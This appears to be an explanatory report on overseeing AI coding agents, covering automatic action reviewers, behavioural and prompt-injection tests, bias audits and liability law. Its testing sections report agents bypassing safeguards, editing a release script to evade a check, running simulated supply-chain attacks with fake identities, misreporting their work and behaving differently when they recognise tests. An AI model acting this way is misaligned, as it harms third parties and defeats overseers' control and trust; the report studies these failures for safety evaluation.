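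Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all 63 harmful ones in each mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode.

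People also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, sessions with manual approval will have more damage to production systems even if manual approval and auto mode work equally well as checks.

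The model's grades could add another error, since Anthropic doesn't report in its post that people checked them. A trial that randomly assigned users to one mode or the other and counted harm in all their sessions would give a much clearer answer.

### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that were easy to misread. They gave the agent 128 instructions, such as to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people had similar jobs. For each instruction, they had worked out in advance which jobs, branches, services or files the agent was allowed to touch.

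The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Of the 142, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent could delete the job from the file that listed it. The reviewer checked the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no checks.

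These rates do not contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on real overstepping, because Ji and colleagues chose cases where the right and wrong targets looked alike, and they caution against comparing the two results. They used one model, simulated tools and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. They did not test people, who might have done just as badly.

The results show a drawback to withholding tool output from the reviewer, which needs information from the cluster to determine whether a job belongs to the user. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Auto mode still allows most edits in the project folder without review.

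*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested more directly whether such facts help. It paired dangerous tasks with safe ones that had the same request and command but ran a harmless tool. Model approvers that saw only the text tended to block both. Approvers that also saw the command's observed effects allowed less harm and blocked fewer safe commands. The paper's own system, Caper, blocked only 1.0% of the safe tasks. People would probably benefit from the same information, since their approval prompts don't show the effects either.

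### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work freely inside a sandbox, and a separate model called Auto-review checks its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 prompts.

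Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. That is close to the 89% in Anthropic's study, but the cases were different and OpenAI did not test people on them. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but it is weak evidence of safety if users approve nearly everything.

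The sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without review, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that Auto-review evaluates only the agent's requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless.

### What people still have to check

A person who no longer answers routine prompts can still oversee an agent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result.

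Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. In 32% of interruptions they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, so the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users catch more harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

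Watching agents continuously also becomes less realistic as they work for longer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Even people who check the work can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

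The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers this an important form of oversight, but concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Auto mode partly undermines this oversight by encouraging Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions.

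Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Someone who examines a few important changes may do better than someone clicking through dozens of prompts, but the study offers only limited support for this. Testers did slightly better early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, missing about 83%. They had no production system of their own to protect, so the advice remains untested, though it may be sound.

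Some of the customers Vorwerck describes already divide the work this way. Besides the Gusto engineer, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro checks Claude's code-review comments before they go to colleagues, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

An operator can build this into the settings so that people don't have to remember to change modes. In Claude Code, an ask rule forces a prompt for a chosen command even in auto mode, so a company could require a person's approval for each release to its live systems and leave routine commands to the reviewer. But the rule matches the command as written, and an agent might get the same result with a script. Withholding the credentials for the live systems from the agent until a person approves the release would prevent that too.

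## What can behavioural testing tell an operator, and what does it miss?

A behavioural test puts a model in a set situation and records what it does. A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices could first give it several hundred trial invoices, some with wrong amounts or planted instructions, and count how often it would pay the wrong amount or the wrong person. A capability test instead measures how much a model can do when asked.

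The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the capability test, in which the model had to take over a simulated company network with its safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the model was told to break in, the result helps an operator judge how much damage it could do, but not how often it would attack a system without being asked.

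### How a test is built

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a behavioural test that begins partway through an office task. Codex's automated reviewer has just refused an action and told the model not to try anything similar. The model still has its tools, and the reviewer is badly configured, so there may be a way around it. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer route, and fails if it retries the action or bypasses the reviewer. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

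The failure rate depends on what the test counts as a failure. Sol's failures were mostly retries, and it exploited the reviewer's bad configuration in only 0.3% of runs. If OpenAI had counted only those exploits as failures, Sol would have looked almost as safe as Astra.

Behaviour also depends on the type of obstacle. In a similar test, the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, instead of a refusal from the reviewer. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This test matters to operators because an agent usually encounters a permission setting as an error message. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards.

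### The same model in different configurations

Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare coding agents in July 2026. Trajectory wrote 72 scenarios in which a web page or other material contained malicious instructions, and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if the agent took a harmful and irreversible action, such as leaking sensitive data or making a fraudulent payment. Anthropic published these results:

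| Model | Checks on its actions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None (full access) | 19.03% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | None | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |

Automatic review cut the success rate against Sol by about 70%, so a single figure for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would mean little unless the settings were reported with it. The test shows much less about the value of the checks for the Claude models. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it means about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, so the zero is mainly evidence about the models.

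Adding an instruction can prevent about as many unauthorised transactions as switching to a newer model. OpenAI tested its models on ambiguous tasks in simulated workplace software, with and without a policy that lists the actions for which the agent must first ask the user. Without the policy, the older model, Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant runs, and the newer one, Astra, did so in 6.8%. With the policy, Sol's rate fell to 7.4%, close to Astra's rate without it, and Astra's fell to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

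### What zero failures in 720 attempts shows

None of the 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/720, or 0.4%, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For any large number n of independent attacks with no successes, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

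The attempts were not independent, however, because Trajectory ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times. Suppose 3% of all possible scenarios fool the model every time and the rest never do. A random sample of 72 would miss all the dangerous ones about 11% of the time, no matter how often each was repeated. The bound for new scenarios is therefore nearer 3/72, or about 4%. If an agent encountered 1,000 planted instructions a month, the earlier bound would allow up to about 4 successful attacks, and this one up to about 40.

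Successful attacks tend to cluster in particular scenarios. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces figures from another benchmark, on which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of single attempts and 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the 15-attempt figure would have been about 7%. The lower observed figure suggests that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others.

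Repeated runs still help find attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of showing up at least once in ten runs.

Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, whereas a real attacker keeps looking for one that works. Trajectory had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the models in the comparison. Twenty days after Anthropic published the results, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict Trajectory's result, because any sample of 72 can miss a highly effective attack.

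### Retesting on cases the developer has not seen

A developer that has seen the test cases can fix those cases without making the system safer in general. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, guarded against this when it tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that got through. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo retested it on a second set of attacks Anthropic never had access to.

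On this second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure may slightly understate its miss rate on unseen attacks, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If auto mode had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks, it would now miss about 8% of them (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

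Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. Anthropic did not report whether the strengthened reviewer also blocks more harmless actions.

### Two tests that rank the same models differently

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would do something similar. It took very hard problems from a hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, which suggests that it is far safer.

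AISI's behavioural test ranked the models the other way round. It simulated a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. Astra created fake identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. No real system was involved, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

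A count of completed attacks partly measures skill, because a weaker model might try and fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. The likelier explanation is that a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to respect every boundary. OpenAI acknowledges that its result of zero covers only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

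The wording of the instructions had a large effect. OpenAI's system card gives a lower overall rate for AISI's test than AISI's own account, which was published later. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An operator can make the same change with almost no effort, though two failures in 500 are still too many for an action this harmful.

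Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies telling it to use its best judgement (27%). A person who read such a request could have refused it, so the rate might be lower for a supervised agent. AISI's result applies most directly to agents that run with nobody available to answer.

Behavioural tests can also lead a developer to hold back a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation and reporting.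 She described a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its limits.

In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a later version. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that version performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. A provider may find this acceptable, but an operator whose staff rely on the agent's reports to check its work might not.

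### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Apollo Research found this in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the highest setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of recognising tests.

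How much a test understates a model's failure rate depends on how often the model recognises the test and how it behaves when it does. Suppose a model behaves perfectly when it recognises a test but misbehaves in 4% of all other cases. If it recognises half of the test runs, the measured failure rate will be 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will be 0.2%, even though the rate in real use is still 4%.

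A model that recognises a simulation may also behave worse, doing things it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. AISI therefore treats recognition as the main limitation of its Astra result. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about real use. But a model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it decided that the real internet was part of an exercise.

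A tester can compare results with and without the runs in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI did this in a simulation based on its staff's past coding tasks, where Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in cases where neither model showed such signs. Recognition stated in the reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's better result, but a model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

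### Test cases unlike the real work

Testers often pick hard or hostile cases because failures are too rare in ordinary ones. This helps them compare models, but the resulting failure rates do not predict how often an operator will see the same failures. Simulations based on past tasks come closer to predicting this. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model it was testing write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

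Astra received 34 such flags (0.063%) and Sol 73 (0.135%). If the rate carried over, an operator that gave Astra 100,000 similar tasks a month could expect about 60 serious violations a month. In one flagged case, a user asked for an emergency release of code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception and attempted the release.

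Even this test differs from real use. When a model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who probably make different requests than staff at a hospital or a bank would. A lower total can also hide a worse result in one category. Astra's total was lower than Sol's, but Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. An operator whose agent can reach many passwords and keys might reasonably care more about that figure than about the total.

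Test results also go out of date. Trajectory tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the comparison on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results. The operator may also make its own changes, such as adding a tool or widening a permission.

### Bias audits for decisions about people

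For systems that make or support decisions about people, the most common legally required test is a bias audit, which compares outcomes between groups. If a hiring tool advances 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule.

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require such audits for commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them every year for differences by race and gender. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not require the tool to reach any particular ratio.

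These audits leave out much of what an applicant would care about. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to score close to 1.0, even though it would reject many of the best candidates. The required audit also doesn't cover age, disability, or whether recruiters correct the tool's mistakes.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer can avoid the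 audit by stating that its recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors, even if in practice they nearly always follow it.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. An employer that breaks the law risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but publishing a bad ratio could lead to a discrimination case that costs more.

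New York State's Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's enforcement agency checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency received two complaints in two years. *Null Compliance* points out that applicants are unlikely to know whether the law covers a tool they encounter, so a system that relies on complaints is unlikely to find many violations.

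### What an operator should test

A provider's test results can help an operator choose a model, but the operator still has to test its own setup, including the model version, instructions, tools, permission settings, any automated reviewer, and the people who check the model's work. The test cases should come from the operator's own work and include some harmless ones so that the operator can count false alarms. The operator should score each case by its outcome, such as whether the money would have left the account or the applicant would have received a rejection.

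Recording which safeguard stopped each error also helps, because the total number stopped can look respectable even when reviewers miss most of the errors that reach them.

To measure this fairly, the operator should mix known errors into the reviewers' normal work without marking them, as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands in its study of permission prompts. Reviewers who know they are looking for planted errors will probably check more carefully than usual.

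The operator should run the test before release and again whenever the provider updates the model or the operator changes the instructions, permissions, reviewers or workload. The operator should keep the old cases when adding new ones, because a fix can break something that worked before. For example, Apollo found that the strengthened reviewer missed some attacks it had previously caught.

Even if a model passes every test, an operator needs about 300 different scenarios to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Few operators can write that many realistic cases. For a failure that would be disastrous even once, such as deleting a production database and its backups, withholding access is safer than relying on a clean test result.

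## Who pays when a model causes harm, and does that make operators more careful?

Narrow permissions, tests and human review cost an operator money, while much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. An operator that considers only its own finances will therefore spend too little on these safeguards. Liability can correct this by making whoever could have prevented the harm pay for it.

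### Three rules for dividing a loss

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to return tenants' deposits, and the agent sends one tenant's €2,000 to the wrong account. The software company that built the agent is the provider, and the letting agency is the operator.

Under negligence law, the tenant has to show that somebody was careless. *Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a discussion in Washington, lists the usual elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The letting agency might have been careless if it ignored earlier wrong payments, and the provider might have been if it knew about the fault and sold the agent anyway. If both took reasonable care, the tenant bears the loss.

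Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careful. Its usual form is product liability, where the injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The claim is mainly against the manufacturer, which here means the provider.

The third rule treats whatever a tool does as the act of the person using it. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of its user and not an agent in the legal sense. The letting agency therefore cannot argue that its software acted by itself. The payment counts as the agency's act, but the tenant may still have to prove that the agency was careless.

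| Rule | What the injured person has to show | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Whoever was careless, often in proportion to their fault |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The provider, however careful it was |
| Responsibility for one's tools | The operator's system did it, plus whatever else the claim requires | The operator, which may then try to recover from the provider |

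### When a precaution pays for itself

Say an operator can spend €40,000 a year on a safeguard that prevents €100,000 of expected harm. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, the safeguard saves it €60,000 on balance and it will buy it. If only a fifth of victims ever recover their losses, the safeguard saves the operator just €20,000 in compensation, so buying it would cost €20,000 more than it saves. The harm is the same in both cases. The operator will buy the safeguard only if

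cost of the precaution < share of the harm the operator pays for × harm prevented

and here the share has to be above 40%.

Negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for the harm a safeguard doesn't prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs €40,000 and prevents €100,000 of expected harm, but another €50,000 of expected harm remains. A court that compared the cost with the harm prevented would call it careless to go without the safeguard. An operator that bought it would owe nothing for the remaining €50,000 under negligence, but would pay for it under strict liability.

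The liability rule also affects whether the operator uses the agent at all. If the agent brings in €80,000 a year before any of these costs, the operator makes €40,000 under negligence and keeps using the agent, even though its total costs (€90,000) exceed what it earns. Under strict liability the operator would lose €10,000 and stop. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that negligence makes people take care, but only strict liability makes them consider how much of a risky activity to do.

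Negligence gives operators a slightly stronger incentive when few victims recover damages, because buying the safeguard frees the operator from all claims. If a fifth of victims recovered, the safeguard would save the operator €30,000 (a fifth of €150,000) under negligence and €20,000 under strict liability, both less than its €40,000 cost. A court could restore the incentive by making the operator pay each successful claimant five times the loss, but few legal systems outside the United States award damages on that scale.

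### Why operators pay for less harm than they cause

An operator cannot pay out more than it has. A 1% yearly chance of a €10 million disaster is €100,000 of expected harm a year, but a company with €2 million in assets would go bankrupt and pay at most €2 million. Its expected payment is therefore at most €20,000 a year, as if only a fifth of victims recovered damages.

Insurance can help because an insurer has the money to pay and can demand safeguards before it covers the risk. But if the premium is the same whether or not the operator has a safeguard, insurance removes the incentive to adopt it. The panellists in Keith's report thought AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer could then face claims from many customers at once.

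Many victims also never claim, or cannot prove what caused their loss. Some of the best figures come from medicine. Localio and colleagues (1991) examined hospital records in New York and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care. Only eight had filed a malpractice claim. A surgical patient at least knows about the operation, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. Proof is likely to get harder as AI agents delegate work. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of others, making it hard to reconstruct who decided what.

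Contracts can shift the loss again, this time to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now tells business customers in its terms that they are "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. JPMorgan Chase similarly warned consumers in October 2026 that if they give an agent their login details, they will have to cover any money it loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

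Such terms can be reasonable when the customer controls the risk. A JPMorgan customer chooses the agent and decides whether to hand over a password. But the bank is better placed to notice a strange payment, and has less reason to look for one if the customer bears the loss. Even careful customers cannot foresee every mistake. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected.

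A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If an AI agent damages a stranger's computer, the provider's terms with the operator do not stop the stranger from suing either of them. The terms can only determine which of them reimburses the other, and a small operator's promise to reimburse is worth no more than the operator's assets.

### Courts treat the model's words as the company's own

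The best-known case on responsibility for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

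Formally, this was a negligence case. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, even though the airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. In practice, an operator that cannot show what care it took may be treated much as it would be under strict liability.

The award also shows how weak the incentive can be. Moffatt, who represented himself, won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, fifteen months after he bought the tickets. Most people who lost a similar amount would probably give up, and the airline would not have to refund them.

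In May 2026 a Munich regional court reached a similar view of Google's AI summaries (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a publishing house together with the word for "scam", which Google suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices. It had confused the publisher with other companies, though none of the pages it linked to connected them. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because Google offered the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

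Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court replied that a false statement remains actionable even if readers could check it, and that the summaries would be of little use if everyone had to check them. The claim did not require Google to be at fault. The court ordered Google to stop making the statements but did not award damages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the decision as an interim injunction. Google said it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

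The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomes the ruling. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that a company should answer for an AI agent as it would for a human one, because otherwise it could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming that every search gets a summary and a tenth of summaries contain mistakes. If even a tiny fraction of those errors led to successful claims, Google might improve the feature, restrict it to safer topics or withdraw it.

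California put part of this principle into section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person, quite possibly the user who approved the action, was partly at fault.

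### What Europe's product rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, which can include a missing security update. Importers and some other sellers can also be liable.

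The directive mostly doesn't make ordinary operators liable. A bank that uses a bought-in agent to sort its own paperwork is not the manufacturer, but it can be if it offers the agent to customers under its own brand, as ActuIA points out. So can a company that substantially modifies a product.

The directive also leaves out much of the harm that AI agents do. It covers death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but only people can claim, not companies. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for data they use for work at all. The directive also excludes purely financial loss. These limits matter for the kinds of failure that agents actually have:

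| What goes wrong | Could the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion |
| A faulty medical system gives a dose that injures a patient | Yes, if a defect caused the injury |
| A coding agent erases a company's customer database | No, because the company cannot claim and the data is professional |
| An agent pays 12,000 in rent instead of 1,200 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
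| A model wrongly rejects a loan applicant | No, if the applicant loses only money |

The people in the last three rows may have claims under contract, negligence or discrimination law. Where the directive does apply, a provider cannot use its terms of service to avoid paying the injured person. A court can also order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the provider refuses.

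The UK may also extend its strict product liability rules to software and AI systems. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed this on 8 October 2026. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish a final report late that year.

### Duties on the operator

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act puts duties directly on operators of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, education and credit. Operators must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

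The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most standalone systems, according to Mondaq. An operator that breaks them can be fined, but the money goes to the state. LG München I noted that the Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and leaves compensation to other laws.

Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets a court presume that a breach of an AI Act duty caused the damage that followed, unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can order an operator to hand over system logs and information about its human oversight. An injured person can also sue the operator's insurer directly, up to the limit of the policy, which reduces the risk of going uncompensated if the operator is insolvent.

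The decree also makes it a crime for a professional operator of a high-risk system to intentionally fail to put the legally required oversight in place, if that failure endangers life or safety. The company itself can be fined 600 to 1,000 "quotas" (about €155,000 to €1.5 million at the standard value of a quota) and banned from public contracts.

The operator's offence is narrow. The decree punishes providers for some grossly negligent omissions but operators only for intentional ones, so a company that appoints overworked reviewers and hopes they will cope would probably not commit it. A wrongly refused loan would also usually fall outside the offence, because it would not endanger anyone's safety. And since the offence depends on oversight that the law requires, it may have little effect on operators until the AI Act's duties apply.

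The EU as a whole has no equivalent. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. Part of the disagreement concerns harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says several members see gaps in how the law protects people and businesses from such tests.

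### Bills and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents. Its main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

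Three proposals would change this in different ways. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026, which MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains that the older AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products.

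| Proposal | When the provider would be liable | When the operator would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not take reasonable precautions | It knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking |
| Trahan's draft | Its model caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Not specified in Stanciuc's report |
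| AI LEAD Act | Its product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, or lacked a warning | It substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it |

Hawley and Murphy's bill would hold operators to a lower standard than providers, because operators would be liable only for recklessness, not carelessness. It also covers only hacking, so it would not help a tenant whose deposit went missing.

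OpenAI already faces several lawsuits. California's attorney general has sued it over the Hugging Face attack, and the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing it under the state's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. OpenAI is defending itself against the non-profit's suit by citing the technical report it published, its decision to slow development and the model it held back.

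These cases may determine whether a company pays for hacking that nobody intended. They are less likely to clarify how to divide a loss between provider and operator, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

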